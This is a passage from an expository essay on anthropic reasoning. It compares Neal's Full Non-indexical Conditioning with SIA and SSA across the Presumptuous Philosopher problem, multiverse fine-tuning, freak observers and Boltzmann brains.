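The limit also weakens the effect of FNC on any single cause of a high density. Neal takes one factor in p, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, and gives it a prior mean of 0.111. The prior for p as a whole covers a range of about 10<sup>5</sup>, and the prior for f covers about 10<sup>3</sup>. The last column shows one factor in f, also with a prior mean of 0.111.

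| V | Mean of the factor in p under FNC | Mean of the factor in f under FNC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

With no interference, FNC raises the estimate of the factor in p by almost a quarter. At V = 10, it no longer raises that estimate, and it lowers the estimate of the factor in f. This is mildly bad news, because f includes such things as the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. Neal calls this disturbing, but the shift is much smaller than the thousandfold one in the Doomsday Argument, and it comes from our seeing no other species.

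Neal's reply works for the planet calculation only if you know very little about the other factors in p. If those factors are fixed, the billion-planet answer keeps an advantage of 10<sup>6</sup> × e<sup>−x</sup>, where x is the number of interfering species it leads you to expect. At x = 1 the advantage is still about 370,000 to 1, and it disappears only when x reaches about 14. But if you have no idea of the other factors' order of magnitude, and consider every power of ten equally likely over a very wide range, the average of p·exp(−fpV) is the same for both calculations, because a higher chance of life on each planet can offset a smaller number of planets.

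Neal's appeal to interference doesn't work against the density version that Bostrom and Ćirković describe. Their two theories agree on the size of the universe and differ a trillionfold in density, but both make civilisations so rare that we would have no neighbour within our horizon. Interference is therefore negligible on both theories, and FNC favours the denser one by a trillion to one. Their philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000, loses, and is willing to bet again. Against this version, Neal can rely only on his argument from companion observers.

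### Theories that differ in size

If theory A gives the universe 10<sup>24</sup> galaxies and theory B only 10<sup>12</sup>, with the same density of observers, both rules favour A by a trillion to one. Companions no longer provide independent support. A larger universe has more star-beings as well as more planets, so the star-beings have the same reason as humans to favour A and to find the conclusion incredible.

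Neal answers by questioning the equal priors. We can judge theories about where eels spawn because we know about other fish and ocean currents, and that knowledge rests on instincts that evolution has tested. We have no comparable basis for judging whether space has the shape of a torus or a sphere. If the torus has to be a trillion times larger, it is just as arbitrary to call the two shapes equally likely as to call the sphere a trillion times more likely.

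This is a fair warning about real cosmology, but it doesn't resolve the thought experiment. Bostrom stipulates that theoretical considerations favour neither theory, and Bostrom and Ćirković point out that the case can test SIA as long as that stipulation is coherent. Neal also allows an exception for rival calculations from the same physical laws, since we have experience of how such calculations go wrong. Equal priors could then be justified for two calculations of the size of the universe, and the trillion-to-one odds would return.

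Neal adds that supporters of B can rescue it by positing a trillion similar universes that differ only in how chance events turned out. This theory, B*, gives someone with your memories as good a chance of existing as A does. Suppose you consider B* only 1% as plausible as A. An experiment that favours B's physics by a million to one would then put B* ahead of A by 10,000 to 1. The philosopher would accept the physicists' conclusion about the laws of nature, but would remain practically certain that at least 10<sup>24</sup> galaxies exist. Supporters of A can also add a trillion universes. Under SIA, the two sides could keep adding universes indefinitely. Under FNC, this stops helping at saturation, when someone with your memories almost certainly exists, though FNC also makes it hard to learn from experiments in universes that large.

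Olum suggests that a theory's prior probability might fall in proportion to the size of the universe it predicts, which would exactly cancel SIA's preference. The argument for this discount compares the theory to a stranger who asks you for a dollar today and promises you ten tomorrow. If you refuse, you think the chance of payment is below 10%. You would also refuse if the stranger promised ten million dollars, so the probability you assign to payment must fall at least as fast as the promised sum grows. The analogy is weak, because a stranger can name any sum, whereas in a serious cosmology the size of the universe follows from the equations.

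Bostrom and Ćirković object that simplicity in science means fewer independent assumptions, not less matter, and that cosmologists aren't reluctant to propose enormous universes. The discount also doesn't apply to their density version, since its two universes are the same size. One could discount the number of observers instead, but that would just be SIA in reverse. *Another presumptuous philosopher*, a 2022 blog post on the dispute, expresses less confidence that their dismissal of Olum's idea succeeds, and offers a different counterexample that doesn't need the discount.

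The discount on larger universes fits FNC less well than SIA. Beyond saturation, FNC stops favoring larger universes, so nothing would offset the discount as size increases further. The discount is also less necessary under FNC. Olum imagines a crank who believes that every planet has 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> copies of itself on "other planes". SIA multiplies the odds of this theory by the number of copies. FNC doesn't raise the theory's odds, because exact copies of Earth don't make it more likely that at least one person with your memories exists.

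Because of saturation, FNC's preference for infinite universes is finite, while SIA's is unlimited. By Neal's estimate, though, duplicates become likely only in a universe so large that the odds can reach about 10<sup>30,000,000,000</sup> to 1 before FNC's preference stops growing. Bostrom's trillion is only 10<sup>12</sup>. FNC avoids giving an infinite universe a probability of exactly 1, but as with SIA, no realistic experiment could overturn its preference.

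### Carlsmith's case for accepting the conclusion

Carlsmith agrees that the philosopher's confidence is a bad result for SIA but argues that SSA without SIA is no better. Suppose Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and two theories disagree about how many observers live elsewhere in it. Those observers can tell that they aren't at the centre, so under SIA their number gives no reason to favour either theory before the experiment. SSA without SIA strongly favours the smaller sphere, because we are a larger share of all observers in it.

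*Another presumptuous philosopher* makes the same point with time in place of space. Humanity has learned that it is alone and will survive until the universe ends, and two theories disagree about how long that will take. A philosopher who accepts SSA without SIA concludes that the shorter future is a trillion times likelier. If this philosopher and Bostrom's swapped cases, neither would have a reason to revise the physicists' odds. FNC agrees with SIA in both cases, because your memories include your early place in history and are equally likely to occur whichever future follows. The post asks whether a third rule could avoid presumption in both cases, which FNC does not do at these sizes, and suggests that probably none can.

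Carlsmith considers SSA's presumption the worse of the two. You wake in a red jacket, the only person in existence, and God is about to toss a fair coin. He will create a million people in blue jackets if it lands Heads, and nobody else if it lands Tails. SSA without SIA makes you nearly certain of Tails, although the coin is fair and has not been tossed yet. Under SIA and FNC, the probability of Heads stays at 1/2.

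Bostrom's shifting reference classes would also give 1/2, by comparing you only with others who know that their jacket is red. Carlsmith replies with a case in which God creates a million people whether a coin lands Heads or Tails. All of them wear red on Heads, but only one does on Tails. If you see red, you should be almost certain of Heads, as Bostrom agrees. But the narrow class leaves you at 1/2, because everyone in it sees red however the coin landed. Bostrom has to use a wider class here, and the switch seems hard to justify except by the answers it gives.

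Carlsmith also thinks it slightly unfair to picture the philosopher losing bet after bet, since such losses almost never happen if SIA is right. Nobody should be completely sure of SIA, either. Someone who gives SSA a 10% chance of being right might keep roughly a 10% credence in the smaller universe once ordinary evidence favours it, which is enough for experiments to matter. Giving SSA some chance of being right would also make FNC's verdict less extreme.

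The main argument for accepting the philosopher's conclusion is that it follows from reasoning many people already accept. *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* compares Bostrom's philosopher to a Beauty who wakes a vast number of times on Tails. If two awakenings make Tails twice as likely as Heads, a trillion awakenings make it a trillion times as likely, and the reasoning doesn't fail at any number in between. FNC gives the same result as long as the awakenings differ in detail. Someone who accepts that Beauty should assign Heads a probability of 1/3 but rejects the philosopher's conclusion needs a relevant difference between the two cases. The best candidate is Neal's point about priors, that we know a coin is fair but have no such knowledge about the size of the universe.

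## Multiverses, infinite universes and Boltzmann brains

The theories in Bostrom's thought experiment differ only in how many observers they predict. Real cosmological theories can also disagree about the laws of physics, and some predict many universes with different laws. String theory, an attempt to unify gravity with the other forces, may allow 10<sup>500</sup> or more sets of laws, which physicists call its landscape. If enough universes form, almost every set will hold in at least one of them. Neal compares the rules in such a multiverse, assuming it is enormous but too small to contain duplicates.

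### The string landscape

Suppose there are 10<sup>600</sup> universes, each with up to 10<sup>350</sup> galaxies. Even with generous assumptions about inhabited planets, there are at most 10<sup>1000</sup> observers, far too few for anyone else to have your exact memories. Suppose also that 10<sup>10</sup> of the 10<sup>500</sup> sets of laws allow intelligent life, that 10<sup>6</sup> of those fit everything you remember, and that every universe with life has the same population.

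A rival theory also predicts 10<sup>600</sup> universes, but gives them all the same laws. Physicists have worked out those laws, which fit your memories. Every universe in the rival theory could have produced you, but under the landscape theory only 10<sup>6</sup> in every 10<sup>500</sup> could have. If the theories were equally plausible beforehand, FNC and SIA both give the landscape odds of 10<sup>6</sup>/10<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>−494</sup>. SSA without SIA excludes the lifeless universes, because they contain no observers to sample, so it gives odds of 10<sup>6</sup>/10<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−4</sup>.

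Now suppose the rival theory has a single set of laws but nobody knows which, and all 10<sup>500</sup> are equally likely. The chance that its laws fit your memories is 10<sup>−494</sup>, but if they do, they fit in every universe. Under the landscape theory, laws that fit your memories certainly hold somewhere, but only in a fraction 10<sup>−494</sup> of universes. Someone with your memories is equally likely to exist on either theory, so FNC favours neither. Under FNC, therefore, a multiverse theory doesn't become more probable merely because it guarantees that some universe is habitable.

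SSA without SIA does favor the landscape, by 10<sup>490</sup> to 1, because the rival would probably have produced no observers at all. Neal finds these odds unreasonable, since the search for unique laws may have poor prospects but surely not that poor. A defender of the multiverse could reply that laws drawn at random from this list really would have produced no life, and that our existence is evidence against such a draw.

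The third rival in the table is a version of intelligent design, in which a designer picks one set of laws from those that allow life.

| Rival to the landscape | Odds for the landscape under FNC or SIA | Under SSA without SIA |
|---|---|---|
| One known set of laws that fits | 10<sup>−494</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| One unknown set out of 10<sup>500</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>490</sup> |
| One unknown set out of the 10<sup>10</sup> that allow life | 10<sup>−490</sup> | 1 |

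The last row looks awkward for FNC because it favours the designer theory so heavily. Neal answers that there is no reason to give the theory equal prior odds, since it assumes without scientific grounds that the designer wanted intelligent life.

These results depend on giving each theory the same number of universes. If the rival with unknown laws predicted only one universe, FNC and SIA would favour the landscape by 10<sup>600</sup> to 1, simply because it is bigger. They would favour it by 10<sup>106</sup> to 1 even over a single universe with known, fitting laws. The neutral result in the second row therefore doesn't settle whether the apparent fine-tuning of physics for life supports a multiverse over a single universe.

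The cosmological constant, which affects how fast the universe expands, is the best-known case of apparent fine-tuning. Its theoretically plausible range is about 10<sup>120</sup> times wider than the range in which galaxies can form. Many physicists explain the small observed value by saying that the constant varies between universes and that observers exist only where it is small. FNC strongly favors any otherwise acceptable theory that predicts a value near zero over this explanation, provided both predict similar collections of universes.

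The choice of rule matters less for questions within a single multiverse theory. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* gives an example with many observers and many independent parts in which the 1/3 and 1/2 approaches to Sleeping Beauty lead to nearly the same inferences. It also notes that multiverse models typically have many observers and many independent parts.

### Freak observers

A black hole slowly evaporates by emitting particles at random. The particles have a minute chance of forming a human brain in any given state, including that of someone reading an instrument that doesn't exist. In a universe with infinitely many black holes, this will happen. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) asks how anyone in such a universe could test a theory by observation.

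The cosmic microwave background, a faint glow left over from the early universe, has a measured temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. If a rival theory puts it at 3.1 kelvin, someone in a large enough universe will still observe 2.7 kelvin on either theory, so learning that someone has observed it favors neither theory. The same is true of every observation in any science. Assuming that our observations are accurate doesn't solve the problem, because random processes can produce a laboratory with an instrument that correctly measures an unusual patch of space.

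Bostrom solves this by applying SSA to the indexical fact that we observed 2.7 kelvin. Almost everyone who measures the temperature will get 2.7 kelvin if that is the true value, but only a tiny fraction will if the true value is 3.1.

Neal argues that FNC solves the problem without SSA, as long as the universe contains no duplicates of you. Fraud and faulty equipment produce wrong results, so they can create freak observers just as black holes can. Among billions of inhabited planets, someone has probably made almost any given mistake. But on either theory, a person with all your memories is very unlikely to exist, and a billion times less likely if that person must also have made a one-in-a-billion error. Your other memories play the same role here as in the coin-flip experiment.

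To estimate when this stops working, Neal assumes that each of the brain's roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, with its connections, stores only one bit of useful information. That allows 2 to the power 10<sup>11</sup> possible sets of memories, or about 10<sup>30,000,000,000</sup>. The observable universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. If each star had an inhabited planet with 10<sup>10</sup> people in each of 10<sup>10</sup> generations, there would be 10<sup>42</sup> observers. The universe would have to be about 10<sup>29,999,999,958</sup> times larger than the part we can see before a duplicate became likely.

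### How FNC loses its evidence

Suppose two theories disagree about a measurement that gives the wrong result once in a billion times. You make the measurement and it supports the first theory. Let M be the expected number of observers who make the same measurement and match you in everything except its result, and suppose M is the same on both theories. The expected number who also share your result is almost exactly M if the first theory is true and M/10<sup>9</sup> if the second is true. SIA compares those two numbers, so it always favours the first theory by a factor of 10<sup>9</sup>. FNC compares the chances that at least one such observer exists. If the matches are independent, the factor is

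$$\frac{1-e^{-M}}{1-e^{-M/10^9}}$$

| Expected observers who match you apart from the result (M) | FNC favours the first theory by | SIA favours it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 1 | 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 1,000 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.6 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>9</sup> |

In the last row, about a thousand people would have your exact memories even if the second theory were true, all of them misled by the same rare error. FNC therefore gives an excellent measurement no weight. The same saturation stops FNC from favouring ever larger universes.

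It is hard to dismiss this problem by treating such universes as a remote possibility, because FNC gives more weight to larger universes. By Neal's figures, unless you start with odds of around 10<sup>30,000,000,000</sup> to 1 against them, FNC will lead you to expect a universe in which you can learn nothing from your measurements.

Under SIA, the evidence can still distinguish between the theories because SIA counts duplicates. But in an infinite universe, both theories may predict infinitely many observers with your memories, and applying SIA then requires comparing two infinities. Cosmologists call the general difficulty the measure problem. They need a rule, or measure, for turning infinite counts into ratios, and different measures can give very different answers.

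### Attempts to rescue FNC

Neal acknowledges that FNC fails in an infinite universe and recommends ignoring infinity for now, as people do in everyday life. An infinite universe also causes problems for ethics and decision-making, since it is hard to say why you should strive for a good outcome here if every outcome happens somewhere. He expects that better theories will remove the infinity or that it will turn out not to matter for local questions. We can only receive information from a finite region, and anyone who lived long enough to hear from distant regions would gain new memories, making duplicates rarer still.

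That last point doesn't help if the universe really is infinite. However many memories you gain, the number of possible sets of memories remains finite, and an infinite universe with enough random variation contains all of them. Bostrom points out that even in the standard Big Bang model, the universe is infinite if space is flat or open and has the simplest topology.

Neal later said, in an online discussion, that the problem of very large universes remains unsolved but probably doesn't affect Sleeping Beauty or the Doomsday Argument. Similarly, physicists in 1850 knew that Newtonian physics couldn't explain some puzzles about light, but were right to expect that solving them wouldn't change the calculations for bridges. This is a reasonable defence of FNC for local problems, since any acceptable repair should give the same answers where there are no duplicates. It gives less support to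 FNC's conclusions about cosmology, where FNC's main advantage over SIA is that its preference for larger universes eventually stops. A repair might remove that advantage, as Armstrong's random bits did.

Another proposal is to count every duplicate's winnings, as in the Sleeping Beauty bet. In the last row of the table, suppose you can bet on the first theory, winning $1 if it is true and losing a larger sum if it is false. If it is true, about 10<sup>12</sup> people with your memories win. If it is false, about 1,000 lose. Someone who cares about the total should accept the bet as long as the loss is below $10<sup>9</sup>. You would do the same if you trusted the measurement.

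This restores sensible behaviour, at least in a finite universe. In an infinite one, the total payoffs are infinite on both theories and the measure problem returns. The proposal also requires you to care as much about your duplicates as about yourself, and it seems odd that a thermometer's usefulness should depend on that. It also doesn't help a scientist who wants to know the temperature and has no bet to make.

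### The same dispute in cosmology

In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) criticise cosmologists who assume that humans are typical observers. They imagine a theory that Jupiter's atmosphere contains many more intelligent beings than Earth does. It would be absurd to reject the theory just because it makes humans unusual. Under FNC and SIA, that is also no reason to reject it, since beings on Jupiter don't have your memories.

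Their alternative is close to FNC. They test a theory by the probability that at least one instance of our data exists, and they cite Neal among earlier critics of typicality. But "our data" means everything humanity has recorded, whereas FNC uses one person's memories.

They illustrate the method with a universe that goes through N cycles, each of them red or blue. Each cycle contains observers with probability p, whatever its colour. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only some are. You observe red. The probability of the data on a theory with N<sub>R</sub> red cycles is

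$$1-(1-p)^{N_R}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and the second theory makes only one of them red. If p is one in a million, the method gives the second theory a probability of about 1/1000, because observers in a red cycle are about a thousand times more likely under the first theory. If p is close to 1, both theories make it nearly certain that someone sees red, and the second theory's probability stays at about 1/2. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result, saying that two theories are indistinguishable if both make our data certain to exist, however many copies each predicts.

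*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* treats this as a mistake about what the observer has learned. "We exist and see red" is stronger than "someone exists and sees red", and using it gives the second theory a probability of 1/1001 whatever p is. SSA without SIA also gives 1/1001. "Someone exists and sees red" and "someone exists and sees blue" can both be true, and Armstrong's objection to FNC is based on the same overlap.

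Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, also reject the "at least one" method. They use the example of drawing a white ball from one of two urns, chosen at random. The first urn has two white balls and eight black, and the second has eight white and two black. Drawing a white ball should lower the probability that you chose the first urn from 1/2 to 1/5. But learning only that the urn contains at least one white ball would leave the probability at 1/2, because that is true of both urns.

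In a small universe, the comparison is unfair to Hartle and Srednicki. The data would include the draw itself, and the chance that someone with those data drew white is 0.2 for one urn and 0.8 for the other, which gives the right answer. The objection works only when so many people in the same situation are drawing balls that someone is sure to draw white from either urn.

Hartle and Srednicki say that treating ourselves as a random sample commits a "selection fallacy", because no physical process selected us. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), the physicist Don Page agrees that nothing selected us but thinks we may still calculate as if something had. Azhar and colleagues support Page's view with an example of five clones in numbered rooms. Each clone has one number giving the order in which it was created and another assigned at random. If clones can bet on either number at odds better than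 the chance of guessing it, the bets do equally well, even though only one of the numbers is random. This shows that probabilistic reasoning doesn't require physical randomness, but it doesn't show which observers you should treat yourself as a sample from.

They answer that you should count only observers whose beliefs about themselves and their surroundings, at some moment, exactly match your current ones. When a theory allows several possible universes, they weight each by its probability multiplied by the number of such observers. Suppose a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one observer in your state, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe with two such observers, one of whom is about to have one. The weights are 1/3 and 4/3, and your chance of a heart attack is 3/5. If you instead weighted each universe containing someone in your state by its probability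 alone, your chance would be 2/3.

This is how SIA works, and Azhar and colleagues compare it to the 1/3 answer to Sleeping Beauty. But they reject SIA for choosing between theories because they consider the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion absurd. In their view, a theory gains support only by predicting that a larger fraction of the observers in your state go on to see what you see, not by predicting more observers. In the measurement example, that fraction is nearly 1 on the first theory and one in a billion on the second, so the evidence favours the first theory equally strongly however large the universe is.

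The difficulty with the split approach is separating rival theories from possible universes within one theory. Suppose one universe contains a million observers in your state and another contains one. Under the split approach, you should be a million times more confident in the first if a single theory gives them equal chances, but equally confident in both if two equally plausible theories each predict one of them. Neal treats these kinds of uncertainty alike, and suggests that Beauty's coin could be replaced by an unknown digit of π. Under the split approach, Beauty would apparently give Heads a probability of 1/3 if a coin decides how often she wakes, but give the corresponding outcome 1/2 if a digit of π does. In the π case, she would then move from 1/2 to 2/3 on learning that it was Monday, which is the kind of shift Elga argued against. A defender could answer that a theory supplies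 the chances of its own universes, while nothing similar supplies the chances of theories.

According to Azhar and colleagues, Srednicki and Hartle acknowledged in 2010 that their earlier method was "not effective for discriminating between theories in a very large universe". They proposed testing each theory together with an explicit assumption about which copy of our data is ours. The assumption needn't make us typical. Azhar and colleagues object that this could save almost any theory. If a theory predicts a background temperature of 2.7 kelvin nearly everywhere and 5 kelvin in a few places, assuming that we live in one of those few places would make it predict that we observe 5 kelvin.

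### Whether you are a Boltzmann brain

The most troubling duplicates are Boltzmann brains. In the standard cosmological model, if empty space is perfectly stable, the universe will expand forever and become almost empty, but random fluctuations will never stop. At any given time, a fluctuation is extremely unlikely to form a brain with your memories, but over unlimited time this will happen repeatedly, and such brains will vastly outnumber people who evolved on planets.

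Suppose you know that the universe contains one ordinary person with your memories and a trillion Boltzmann brains with the same memories. FNC gives no probability that you are one of the brains, because it assigns probabilities only to what the universe contains, which you already know. SIA makes each of these observers equally likely to be you, which implies that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

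SIA also favours theories that predict Boltzmann brains, just as it favours the theory of Olum's crank. If one theory predicts only the ordinary person and a second adds the trillion brains, SIA favours the second by a trillion to one, while FNC keeps the odds even. Waiting to see whether you dissolve into empty space wouldn't help much, since other Boltzmann brains would form with false memories of having waited.

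Azhar and colleagues don't favour the second theory for its extra observers, but they agree that you would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain if it were true. If the theories start out equally likely, then almost certainly either the first is true and you are an ordinary observer, or the second is true and you are a Boltzmann brain whose scientific knowledge is an accident. There is almost no chance that the second theory is true and you can do science, so they conclude that theories dominated by Boltzmann brains are useless, though not that they are false. This conclusion gives a practical reason to work on other theories, but it leaves the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain at about 1/2.

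Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, argue that you can accept such a theory without concluding that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. They assume that, before you learned any cosmology, you were right to be confident that you were an ordinary observer. If the odds were 100 to 1 against your being a Boltzmann brain, your evidence would have to be 100 times more likely for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer to make the odds even. But it is less likely for a Boltzmann brain, because a randomly formed brain could have any jumble of sensations, while an ordinary observer's experiences have to be fairly coherent, as yours are.

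Your evidence can therefore support the existence of countless Boltzmann brains without supporting the claim that you are one. If A supports B and B supports C, A may still not support C. For example, learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes "2 or 3" more likely, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes "3 or 4" more likely, but "1 or 2" rules out "3 or 4".

The argument requires giving up the principle that you are equally likely to be any of your duplicates. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reject this principle because of what it implies when combined with one further plausible premise. Together they imply that no evidence could make a universe dominated by your Boltzmann duplicates more than 50% likely, even supposing you are an ordinary observer. SIA commits its users to the principle, so they can't accept this solution. FNC doesn't include the principle, but it doesn't supply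 the solution's starting assumption either, since "I am an ordinary observer" is an indexical claim.

They also argue directly against treating evidence as "someone observed this". Suppose an urn holds either two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red, which you consider equally likely. You know that many other people have drawn from it and that both colours have come up. You then draw a red marble, which should raise the probability of two reds to 2/3. The fact that someone drew a red marble can't raise it, because you already knew that. FNC still gives 2/3 in a universe without duplicates, since you didn't know that someone with all your memories would draw red. In a universe with enough duplicates drawing from the same kind of urn, someone with your memories was bound to draw red either way, so FNC leaves the probability at 1/2.
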